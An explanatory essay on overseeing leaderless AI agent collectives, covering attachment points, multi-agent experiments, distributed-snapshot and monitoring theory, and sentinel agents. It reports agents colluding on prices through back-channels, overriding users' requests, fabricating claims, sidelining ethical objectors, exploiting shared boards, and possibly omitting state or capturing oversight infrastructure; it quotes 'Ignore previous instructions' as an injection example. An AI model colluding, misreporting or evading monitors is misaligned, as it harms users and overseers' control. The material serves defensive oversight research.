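# Human oversight of AI agent collectives that have no central node

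## Leaderless agent collectives and the places where people can attach to them

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result, and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a chatbot that only answers a prompt does not count as one.

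Agents increasingly work alongside other agents. They exchange messages, read each other's files, and share budgets and calendars. In one common design, a single agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. In a leaderless collective, agents coordinate by exchanging messages or leaving notes, and no single agent or server directs them all.

An overseer is a person with the authority to inspect the collective and to halt or change what it does. Overseeing an orchestrated group is simple to picture because a person can read the orchestrator's instructions and stop the group by stopping the orchestrator. A leaderless collective has no orchestrator, so the overseer has to look for other attachment points, places in the system where a person can observe, intervene, or both.

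### Command, channel and ownership

"No central node" can mean that no agent commands the rest, so no single set of instructions explains what all the agents are doing. It can also mean that no single channel carries all the messages, so people can't monitor them all in one place. Or it can mean that no single owner runs all the agents, so nobody can order all of them shut down on their own authority.

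A system can easily lack one of these and have the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements that have no commander, although one organisation owns every agent. In a "collaborative swarm", agents with different specialisms communicate with one another about a shared problem. In a "distributed autonomous task force", each agent has its own standing job, such as working for the HR or finance department, and has to discover the others as it works. The organisation could still switch off either group quickly.

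Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a mixed case. Researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and one forum, and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents divided up the work themselves, but they shared a forum and an owner, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on which findings were new and valid. The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have thousands of owners and no commander, but their posts all sit on one platform. A collective can also have a commander without a common owner or platform. For example, a lead agent at one company could hand out work to agents that other companies run, over whatever connection each of them offers.

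Reid and colleagues (2026) base their framework on who owns the agents, which determines who can act. Under "singular governance", one organisation can reach every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In "open environments" there is no common authority, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly reserve the word "society" for populations under shared rules. They don't apply it to agents that meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels and have no means of settling disputes. For an overseer, the practical difference is whether someone has written rules and can enforce them.

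### Six places to attach

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early attempt to map the options for oversight, covers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in deployments that range from centralised to decentralised. It includes hardware and software providers among the parties who could help. There are six candidate places where people could attach to a leaderless collective.

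The host is the machine and harness on which an agent runs. It gives the fullest view of one agent: its instructions, any reasoning text the model produces, each tool call, and every message sent or received. An overseer there can kill the agent, require approval before certain actions, or set hard limits on how fast it acts and how much it spends. Each machine's operator has to agree to this, so oversight may take one agreement or thousands, depending on how many operators there are. Stopping a host stops only what runs on it, and the agent may already have handed work to others. For this reason, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, want shutdown mechanisms to track every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere.

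An overseer who taps the message link between two agents can see what they send each other, but not what either does with it. The overseer can also drop or delay messages, or cut the connection. Tapping encrypted traffic requires the cooperation of at least one end, while the network operator's consent may be enough if the traffic is unencrypted. However, Reid and colleagues warn in the 2026 framework that agents may drift from ordinary language into more efficient formats that people cannot interpret without special tools, even if the agents don't intend to hide anything.

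Agents can also coordinate without a direct channel that people could monitor. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game in which each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

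That board was a shared medium, a store that many agents read and write, such as a wiki, message board or file cache. A person with access to the store can see what agents left there for the group, often with a history of edits, but not the agents' private messages or which notes changed another agent's behaviour. Correcting or deleting a note affects every later reader, and locking the store stops all writing to it. The person needs consent from the store's operator, who may have no connection to the collective. For example, *Worse Together* (2026) mentions agents that hijacked somebody else's public wiki in 2026.

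Most agents eventually need something from outside, such as a tool, computing time or a payment, and the gateways that supply these things are a fourth place where people can attach. A gateway's operator sees requests and amounts, which cover many of the agents' consequential acts, but not the conversation behind them. The operator can refuse a request, cap the rate or freeze an account, and needs no permission from the agents' owners beyond the terms they accepted when they signed up. Some misbehaviour is obvious without reading any messages. In one Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Payment networks are already building gateways that recognise agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and according to Reid and colleagues it lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see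 that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

The issuer of identities and credentials knows which agents it has registered and, if it checks, who stands behind each one. It can revoke an agent's credential, but this restricts the agent only where other parties refuse to deal with agents that lack one. Coverage is currently poor. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and an agent without a verified identity can misbehave and return under another name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. With roughly 88 agents per person, any count of "independent" agents on the platform is close to meaningless.

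The last place where people can attach is the supplier of the model. If the agents reach the model through the supplier's servers, the supplier handles the prompts and outputs of every agent, whoever owns it, and is perhaps the only party in an open environment that does. It can suspend accounts, block certain outputs or change the model, but its contracts with customers limit how much it may look at. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the supplier cannot see or stop anything after release. Any change or flaw in a shared model reaches every agent that uses it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same model to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents this similar will also tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

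A collective may have many of some of these six kinds of place and few of others. For example, it may have thousands of hosts and links but depend on one message board, one payment provider and one model. So a group without a commander may still have a bottleneck, which may belong to a company that doesn't know the group depends on it.

### Why watching each agent is not enough

People can observe the most at the host, but confirming that every agent on every host behaves well would not show that the collective does. As Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Two experimental papers from 2026 support this claim with quantitative results.

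In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving several users, the coordinator, with a team in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios with five frontier models in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging code before a release. In one budget scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens of model output (a token is a fragment of a word) against a budget of 100 million. Only some teams had a channel for messages. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, and those without a channel collapsed completely in two of the four. In the group-order setting, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams with a channel did.

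In the group orders, the fault lay in messages that were sent but not read in time. One user has a special requirement, such as eating early because of medication, and some agent eventually commits the order for everyone. Somebody had sent the requirement to the committing agent in 94–99% of the team episodes that ended in an order, but the message had entered that agent's context, the text the model works from, before it committed in only 47–67%. The order met the requirement in 56–68% of cases where the message had entered the context, compared with 19–36% where it had not.

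Consider what a monitor on each host would have recorded here. The asking agent sent a clear and timely request. The committing agent placed a sensible order, given what it had read. Neither log contains an obvious fault, because the failure was in the timing between them. (There was misconduct as well. Between 65% and 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, included at least one edit that overrode a user's request, and a Claude model acting as judge found fabricated claims about people in over half of the episodes it rated. The researchers did not check that judge against human raters, and they do not claim that either behaviour caused the gap.)

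Researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed and found that a control at a gateway helped. In plain reruns, teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a designated lead check out made almost no difference, at 47.4% and 29.4%. A guard in the ordering tool that blocked checkout until the agent had read its pending messages raised the figures to 73.1% and 62.3%. At least for this kind of failure, a leaderless group seems able to gain more from one well-placed check than from a leader, though a team lead did help in other settings of the same study.

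*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines wrongdoing rather than miscoordination. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups built on the same model. Ten were consulting assignments, modelled on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, where the profitable answer tends to be the harmful one. The other two were software jobs: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a treatment policy for intensive care that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. With the model Opus 4.1, the groups' consulting proposals scored 0.55 higher than single agents' on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics (adherence to the behaviour specification that Anthropic publishes for its models), on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more assignments, but refusals explain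 only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also rated the groups' work as less ethical.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two mechanisms. First, agents with a narrow sub-task, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering the harm, whereas single agents, which saw the whole problem, always reasoned about it. Second, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored them and then left the objectors off later emails. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved it, despite having built a more balanced algorithm itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm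 in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board.

These findings may not fully carry over to leaderless groups, because many of the groups tested had managers. But across 90 sampled configurations of the consultancy, including flat and random ones, structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. With the later Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and groups nearly vanished in the consulting task (from 0.48 to 0.045) and in the sepsis task, but it stayed at its full size in the news task. The GPT models tested showed no consistent gap, in one case because single agents already scored low. The gap is therefore not universal, but it occurs often enough that testing one agent is not sufficient grounds for approving a large group of copies.

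### Governed markets, and the centre they bring back

If much of the trouble arises from interactions between agents, one response is to govern those interactions. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills. No developer would then have the whole system in a laboratory to test. They propose confining such agents to markets with controlled borders.

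An agent could join the collective only with a cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Data would come in through vetted gateways, and people would check outputs such as payments or code execution before they took effect outside the collective. Every transaction would go into a log that nobody can alter. Before a high-stakes task, an agent might have to deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents, first by raising fees or limiting rates for the agents concerned, and in extreme cases by pausing all non-essential activity. The triggers would be secret so that agents could not learn to stop just short of them. Several independent bodies of trained human overseers would have the power to investigate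 and intervene.

This approach is appealing because overseers would regulate transactions they can see and would not have to work out what goes on inside any model. But a market with one directory, a compulsory gateway and a pause button has a central node. Nobody commands the agents in it, but they again share a common channel, and somebody owns that channel. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and that powerful people, or the collective of agents itself, might capture that infrastructure and switch off the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They answer that the governors must remain accountable and incorruptible, which restates the problem. They also doubt the human checks at the border, since a capable collective could send the people there more requests than they can verify.

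Despite these problems, the proposal could still work for owners who can choose where their agents run. A bank, for example, might accept a central gateway in exchange for the ability to pause agents. A more serious limit is that a market governs only the agents inside it. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no party has the standing to impose identities or enforce a shutdown across the whole population. Nobody can therefore compel agents outside the market to join it. For collectives that form outside any market, or whose members would not accept a centre, overseers can use only the attachment points that already exist.

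### An example collective with four failures

How well overseers can monitor a leaderless collective depends partly on how many of its messages they can read. Suppose a collective has 1,000 agents, and each exchanges messages with 10 fixed peers. No agent directs the others, and no server carries all the traffic. Each agent sends 100 messages a day, for a total of 100,000. There are 5,000 links (1,000 × 10 ÷ 2, since each link has two ends), and each carries 20 messages a day. If the overseers have enough staff to read 500 messages a day, they can read 0.5% of the total, which is everything that five agents send or everything that passes over 25 links.

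Four things can go wrong in it.

Failure A is a single compromised agent. All 100 of its daily messages are openly harmful, and anyone who reads one will recognise it.

Failure B is a false claim that agents pass from neighbour to neighbour in good faith. The claim can reach at most 10 other agents in one step, 100 in two and 910 in three. Each message looks like ordinary information to a reader who doesn't know the facts.

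In Failure C, 20 agents act together and produce 200 pairs of linked messages a day. Each pair looks harmless unless somebody reads both messages. One might ask for a piece of code and the other for the setting that makes that code dangerous.

Failure D is a slow shift in the behavior of the whole population. For example, all the agents might ask for human approval a little less often each week. No agent stands out, and no single message is wrong.

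Overseers who can read 500 messages will probably want a detector, a program that scans every message and flags suspicious ones. Its usefulness depends largely on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are harmful, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that it flags. For failure A, the base rate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. A detector that catches all 100 harmful messages and has a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The overseers would receive 1,099 alerts, about 9% of them real, and would have time to read fewer than half. For them to read every alert, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%.

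Failure C is much worse, because the detector has to judge pairs of messages. The day's 100,000 messages form about 5 billion pairs, of which 200 are harmful, or one in 25 million. A detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless pair in a million would still raise some 5,000 false alerts a day. If both halves of a pair always travelled over the same link, there would be only 950,000 pairs to check, but nothing requires the 20 agents to send them that way.

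The base rate of failure B depends on who is counting, since a reader without the facts would put it at zero. Failure D has no individual instances to count, because any message from the last day could equally well have come from the first, and only the proportions of different kinds of message have changed.

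## What can be known about a system that nobody sees whole

Even if every host in the example collective kept a perfect log, and a program read all of them, an overseer could not simply look up what the collective was doing at noon. The logs would come from 1,000 machines, each with its own clock, and each machine's state would have changed by the time its report arrived. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their results show limits on what any observer, human or machine, can know.

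### Order without a common clock

Clock times can't reliably order events on different nodes if the nodes' clocks disagree. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines an order that needs no clocks. Event a happened before event b if both occurred on the same node and a came first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, so neither could have influenced the other through the system's messages.

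Suppose agent P approves a payment and agent Q changes the account number it goes to. If P sent Q a message after approving, and Q received it before making the change, the approval came first. If no chain of messages connects the two events, the message record doesn't show which came first. Many pairs of events in a large collective are unconnected in this way, so there is no single ordered list of what happened and no moment that all the nodes share as "now".

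Lamport also showed how to number events so that an effect always has a higher number than its cause. Each node keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches it to every message. A node that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. But a higher number doesn't prove that an event came later, because concurrent events are numbered arbitrarily.

Lamport proved that synchronised physical clocks never date an effect before its cause if they disagree by less than roughly the shortest time in which an event on one node can affect another. Language-model agents usually take seconds to compose a message, so clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second should put most of the agents' decisions in the right causal order. This makes events easier to order for overseers of agents than for engineers who debug fast processors, as long as the overseers can trust the clocks.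 However, a host's owner can set its clock to any time, and a collective may have thousands of owners.

### A snapshot that counts each permission once

Suppose three nodes, P, Q and R, share one permission to spend from a budget, and whichever node holds it can pass it on. Messages travel from P to Q, Q to R and R to P. An overseer wants to check that exactly one copy of the permission exists.

An overseer who polls agents one at a time can overcount or undercount. Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, pass a single permission among themselves. If the overseer polls P before P passes the permission to Q, and polls Q after it arrives, the tally is two. If the overseer polls Q before the transfer and P after it, the tally is zero. Even polling all three at the same instant could miss a permission in transit.

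Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds with several cameras and piecing the pictures together. Their solution uses a special message, the marker, which has no effect on the nodes' ordinary work:

1. The node that starts the snapshot records its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels.
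2. When another node receives its first marker, it records its own state, and records the channel that the marker came through as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing channels, again before any other message.
3. When a node that has already recorded its state receives a marker, it records the contents of that channel as every message that arrived there after its own recording and before the marker.

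The snapshot shows one permission, at P, in the sequence where polling counted two. P records that it holds the permission, sends a marker to Q, and then passes the permission to Q. Messages on a channel arrive in the order they were sent, so the marker reaches Q first. Q records that it has no permission and that the channel from P is empty, then sends a marker to R. R does the same for itself and the channel from Q, then sends a marker to P. P has received nothing from R since recording its own state, so it records that channel as empty.

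In the sequence that made polling count zero, Q starts the snapshot. Q records that it has no permission and sends a marker to R, while P sends the permission to Q. The marker goes through R to P, which also records that it has no permission and sends a marker to Q. P sent the permission before the marker, so the permission arrives first, and Q records it as a message in transit. The snapshot again shows one permission, this time on the channel from P to Q.

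A consistent snapshot records a state the system could have passed through, covering every node and the messages in transit. *Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection* (2013) gives the underlying condition: the record may include an event only if it includes everything that happened before it. No message can therefore appear as received but not sent. But the system may never have been in the recorded state. If node P sends one message and node Q then independently sends another, the snapshot may contain the second and not the first. The snapshot is still useful because Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end.

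A snapshot of the example collective takes 10,000 markers, one in each direction on each of the 5,000 links. The markers need at least four steps to reach every agent, because each has only 10 peers. Software can handle this easily, but overseers who can read 500 messages a day cannot read 1,000 recorded states. They need a program that checks the snapshot for a property they have written down in advance.

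### Properties that last and properties that pass

Chandy and Lamport designed the snapshot to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. One of their examples is deadlock, in which nodes wait for each other and none can continue. A leaked secret is also stable. Once an outsider has read a password, no later event undoes that, although changing the password makes the leak harmless. If the snapshot shows a stable property, the property is true by the time the snapshot ends. If it does not, the property was false when the snapshot began but may have become true since.

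Some properties are temporary, such as two agents holding the same key at once, and occasional snapshots catch them only by luck. If the overlap lasts 30 seconds and the overseers take one snapshot an hour, their chance of catching it is 30 in 3,600, or less than 1%. A snapshot can also show an overlap that never happened, because the state it records may never have occurred.

Snapshots help with the four failures of the example collective to different degrees. Failure A, the compromised agent, needs no snapshot, because its own host's log is enough to detect it. In Failure C, the fact that the agents sent two linked messages remains true afterwards, so even a late snapshot would contain the evidence if it included the hosts' logs. The spread of the false claim in Failure B is stable only if agents retain what they read, and a language model with a limited context may not. Failure D, the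 slow shift in behaviour, is not a property of any single state, so a snapshot would help only if the hosts kept counts over weeks. The nodes could also average these counts by gossip, exchanging running estimates with their peers.

### "Possibly" and "definitely"

To catch a property that holds only briefly, an observer must also consider the states between snapshots. In Cooper and Marzullo's *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (1991), every node reports each relevant change to a monitoring process, along with a vector timestamp that lists the latest event on every node that could have influenced the sender. The monitor uses these timestamps to identify concurrent events and reconstruct every order of events that fits the record. A property possibly held if it is true at some point in at least one of these orders, and definitely held if it is true at some point in all of them.

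Suppose P and Q each take a copy of a key and later give it up. If P sent a message after giving up the key, and Q received it before taking its own copy, they did not hold the key at the same time. To conclude that they definitely did, we need a record showing that P took the key before Q gave it up and that Q took it before P gave it up, both in Lamport's sense of "before". Two well-timed messages, one in each direction, would be enough. If no messages link the agents, even indirectly, we can conclude from the message record only that they possibly held the key together.

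Cooper and Marzullo wrote for programmers, who find "possibly" nearly as useful as "definitely" because a program that could have entered a forbidden state almost certainly has a bug, whether or not it did so this time. An overseer could likewise treat "possibly" as a reason to repair the permission system, but it would be a poor reason to penalise a particular agent's owner.

The number of states to check grows like kⁿ for n nodes with up to k events each. Counting only the 100 messages that each agent sends in a day, two agents have up to 10,000 joint states, ten agents have 10²⁰, and all 1,000 agents have 10²⁰⁰⁰. There is probably no shortcut that always works. *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for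 which nobody has found one. The problem is hard even when the n nodes don't communicate and each switches just one variable from false to true. Every combination of values is then a possible state, so checking whether some state satisfies a given formula means checking whether any values make the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Overseers can avoid the hardest cases by choosing carefully which properties to check. Chase and Garg found an efficient method for a class of properties that includes any set of conditions on single nodes joined by "and". *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (2020) gives the example of two processes that are both in a critical section, which is code meant for one process at a time. Two agents with the same key fit the same pattern. For harder properties, *Techniques and Applications of Computation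 Slicing* describes how to discard irrelevant states before the search. This reduced the work exponentially in experiments, although finding the right states to discard is itself NP-complete in general. Roughly synchronised clocks also reduce the work under reasonable assumptions, according to *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*.

Cooper and Marzullo also describe how a monitor can establish that a property holds right now, by making a node wait before any step that could make the property false. The check itself takes few resources, but the waiting can change how the system behaves. Sometimes a local control is better than any of these methods. Cooper and Marzullo mention a pressure vessel whose sensor closes a safety valve directly and reports the dangerous pressure only afterwards. Similarly, a key server that refused to lend the same key twice would prevent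 the overlap, so nobody would have to reconstruct it from logs.

### When a node goes silent

All these methods depend on reports, which may not arrive. Lamport observed that without physical time, nobody can distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this kind of uncertainty can prevent agreement, because any protocol for agreeing on a yes or a no might run forever if delays have no limit and even one process may be faulty.

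*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* proposes getting round such results with detectors that suspect nodes of having crashed and may be wrong. In practice, these detectors often use a timeout. An agent in the example collective sends a message every 14.4 minutes on average. If messages come at random times, about 1.6% of the gaps last longer than an hour, so a one-hour timeout would raise some 1,550 false suspicions a day, three times as many as the overseers could read. A two-hour timeout would raise about 24 a day, and a three-hour timeout only about one every three days, but with the three-hour timeout an agent that had really dropped out of sight would go unnoticed for three hours.

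Hosts could shorten the wait by sending a signal every few seconds, but if the signal stops, the overseer still doesn't know whether the machine has crashed, the connection has failed or the owner has switched off reporting. An overseer who needs the system to be safe even when signals stop has to use something like a lease, a permission that expires unless somebody renews it.

### Verdicts from monitors that may fail

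A monitor that collects every report would be a central node. In decentralised runtime verification, several monitors instead each observe part of a running system, and researchers study whether their separate verdicts can be combined into a correct one.

*On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) proves that "yes" and "no" are not always enough when monitors may crash and cannot wait for one another. In one example, the monitors check that all participating nodes follow the same leader and that the leader is one of them. Suppose node 1 reports that it follows node 2, and node 2 has not reported. A monitor that sees only this gives the verdict "orange", because node 2 may still report. If node 2 then reports that it follows itself, a monitor that sees both reports gives "green". If node 3 then reports that it follows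 itself, the verdict is "red", and no further report can change it. The system passes if there is at least one green and no red. No scheme with only two verdicts can check this property. More generally, if the right answer can alternate through k stages as evidence comes in, k + 1 verdicts always suffice, and some such properties need at least k.

Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, extended the result to rules about sequences of events. One such rule is that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement, which must not come before the request. An overseer might well want to enforce the same rule for approvals. A single monitor that sees every event can check it with four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. Four verdicts are too few when two unreliable monitors check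 two such rules together, because one monitor may have seen only an approval and the other only the request. A dashboard that reduces partial reports to a green or red light can therefore be wrong even when every monitor accurately reports what it saw.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues also point out that monitors that save traffic by attaching their information to the system's own messages can miss violations if the nodes rarely communicate. Rules about which event came first in real time are also difficult to monitor, because monitors in general cannot detect that order when delays have no limit (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025).

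Each event needs more witnesses when monitors may report falsely than when they may only crash. Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, calculated how many monitors must witness each event for every correct monitor to be able to reconstruct the full record. If up to t monitors may crash, t + 1 witnesses are needed so that at least one survives. If up to t may lie, 2t + 1 are needed. Even if t witnesses conceal a real event, t + 1 honest ones still report it, and t liars can't produce t + 1 reports of an invented event. An outsider who trusts no single monitor should likewise accept a verdict only when at least t + 1 monitors agree on it.

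In the example collective, each message has two witnesses by default, the host that sends it and the host that receives it. Two witnesses are enough if one might crash, but three are needed if one might report falsely. If the 20 agents of Failure C also controlled what their hosts reported, each message would need 41 witnesses. Even if the hosts copied every message to all the other peers of its sender and receiver, each message would have at most 20 witnesses.

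Rodríguez and colleagues connect their result to a weakness in deployed networks such as Chainlink, whose nodes jointly report prices to blockchains. They cite a security analysis that found a dishonest node taking its turn as leader could bias the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

They also prove an asymmetry that matters for oversight. For rules such as "no two nodes may announce conflicting decisions", a monitor can report a violation as soon as it sees one, but it cannot give the all-clear without the complete record, since the missing part might contain a violation. Overseers who read 0.5% of the messages can therefore prove that agents broke such a rule, but not that they kept it. (They can estimate how often agents break it, which is a weaker kind of knowledge.)

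### How far the theory applies to AI agents

The snapshot algorithm assumes that every node follows the protocol, and the later results assume a limit on how many don't. Language-model agents may not satisfy either assumption. An agent told to record its own state may leave something out, by mistake or to further its task, and after one such omission by P, the permission would be missing from the snapshot. A limit on the number of false reports is hard to justify when many agents run on the same model and so tend to fail together.

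The theory also works only for properties that can be written as a formula, such as "two agents hold key 17." It can't handle "these two messages together explain how to break into a hospital's network," because that depends on what the messages mean. Overseers could ask another language model to judge the meaning, but with so many pairs to check, even rare mistakes would produce enough false alerts to make the real cases hard to find.

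Researchers have only recently begun to adapt the theory to agents. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) reported that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents, and that no framework could detect violations in practice. By June, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) had provided a formal model of agents with a shared memory and tool registry, and a machine-checked proof about its detector. But the model does not directly match any one deployed system, and broader tests on real systems have yet to be done.

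One way to address misreporting is to record events in the host rather than in the agent. The harness already handles the agent's messages and tool calls, so it can timestamp them, send markers and record messages in transit without involving the model. Rodríguez and colleagues rely on a similar separation, in which monitors may lie but cannot alter the system they observe or forge its records, for example because events carry cryptographic signatures. A harness can also log details that an agent might not report. In the group orders of *Worse Together*, for example, it could have logged separately when a message arrived and when it entered the agent's context, which would have shown whether the message could have influenced the decision.

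This works best where one organisation runs all the hosts and keeps the recorder out of the agents' reach. Elsewhere, an owner can modify the harness or refuse to run the recorder. One host that doesn't forward markers can prevent a snapshot from ever finishing, and the other hosts cannot distinguish a withheld marker from a delayed one.

Agents can also influence each other through channels that the recorder doesn't cover. Lamport described a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may date the second request before the first, because it has no record of the call. The public listings board in Anthropic's pricing experiment was a similar channel, since a log of direct messages would not have covered it.

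Finally, even a complete and accurate record doesn't show which messages were harmful. In Failure C, the overseers' logs would contain both halves of every harmful pair, but the overseers would have no formula for finding those pairs.

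## Sentinel agents

Finding a harmful message in a complete record requires understanding what the messages mean. Overseers of the example collective can read only 500 messages a day, so they may give most of the reading to a sentinel, a dedicated agent or program that inspects other agents' messages or actions and raises alerts or blocks them. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes a design for such agents and tests a prototype.

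### From a message to an alert

The prototype monitors three agents that plan a trip and post to a shared channel. One drafts the itinerary, one looks up routes and prices, and one offers bookings. If the booking agent posts an offer that contains the words "Ignore previous instructions", the offer is an attempt at prompt injection, which means planting commands in text that another agent will read.

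A sentinel can intercept the offer, holding it back until the checks finish, or take a copy while the offer travels on. The prototype takes copies and runs up to three checks:

1. Rules compare the text with four fixed patterns, which cover well-known phrases like the one in the offer.
2. A behavioural check ignores the content and looks at the sender's habits. It flags more than eight messages from one sender within ten seconds, and it looks within each conversation for repeated probing and messages of abnormal length.
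3. A language model reads the message in context and gives a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack: prompt injection, data leaks, false statements, misuse of tools and false identity. The sentinel flags the message if the score for prompt injection reaches 0.70 or any other score reaches 0.50.

The sentinel then sends an alert to the shared channel, to dashboards that people can watch, and to a program called the Coordinator. The Coordinator can quarantine the booking agent, after which its relay drops whatever the agent sends. A sentinel that intercepts messages could have blocked the offer, or removed the dangerous words, before any agent read it. Either kind of sentinel can also escalate the case to a person, who needs time to read it.

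### Four deployments

Gosmar and Dahl distinguish four ways to deploy a sentinel. The last column of the table applies each to the example collective, whose messages travel over 5,000 separate links.

| Deployment | What it sees | What it can block | Delay it adds | In the example collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar, a companion program on one agent's host | Everything that agent sends and receives | Any of those messages | The time of the check | 1,000 sidecars, each seeing about 200 messages a day |
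| Proxy, a gateway to the shared channel | Every message that enters or leaves the channel | Any of those messages | The time of the check, plus a detour and possible queues | Impossible without rerouting all traffic through a new server |
| Continuous listener, a subscriber to the channel | A copy of every message on the channel | Nothing before delivery | None | Possible only if the hosts forward copies |
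| Hybrid | Whatever its parts see | Whatever its proxy and sidecars handle | Depends on which checks hold messages back | Sidecars, plus a listener for hosts that agree to forward copies |

The delay comes almost entirely from the language model. On a laptop, the rules and the behavioural check each took less than a tenth of a millisecond for nearly every message. Gemma 4 12B took 9.5 seconds per message on average, and the smaller Qwen3 8B took 5.6. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that at this speed a local model suits a sentinel that only listens, but not one that holds interactive messages until they are checked.

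Each agent in the example collective sends a message every 14.4 minutes on average, which is slower than a live conversation, so a delay of 9.5 seconds would lengthen that interval by only about 1%. A sidecar that checked its own agent's outgoing messages would need 16 minutes of computing a day. A single laptop that checked every agent's messages would need 11 days to process one day's traffic. Blocking sidecars therefore look practical for a slow collective, and spreading them over the hosts solves a capacity problem that a central listener would have to solve by buying more machines.

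The owner of a malicious agent has no reason to accept a sidecar on its host, but sidecars on other hosts can still monitor the messages those hosts exchange with the agent. If half of all hosts ran sidecars and the agent's host did not, its peers' sidecars would still monitor about half of its messages. How many sentinels to install, and on which hosts, depends on the shape of the network.

### Doing without the Coordinator

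Gosmar and Dahl describe their architecture as combining "centralized governance with distributed enforcement". The Coordinator is a central node because it writes the detection rules, sets the thresholds, collects the alerts and decides which agents to quarantine. If it fails, the alerts have no effect, and an attacker who took control of it could quarantine any agent.

Without a Coordinator, each sentinel needs its own copy of the rules, signed by the overseers so that nobody else can change them. Updates will reach some hosts later than others, so two sentinels may disagree about a message simply because one has outdated rules. Every alert should therefore include the version of the rules that produced it.

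Without a central node, no relay carries all the traffic, so quarantining a suspect agent with ten peers requires all ten to refuse its messages. If only nine comply, the suspect can still reach the whole collective through the tenth. The alert therefore has to reach all ten hosts, and each must decide whether to trust it, because a false alert could cut off an honest agent just as easily. Someone also has to combine alerts from different sidecars, since each sidecar monitors only its own agent's conversations.

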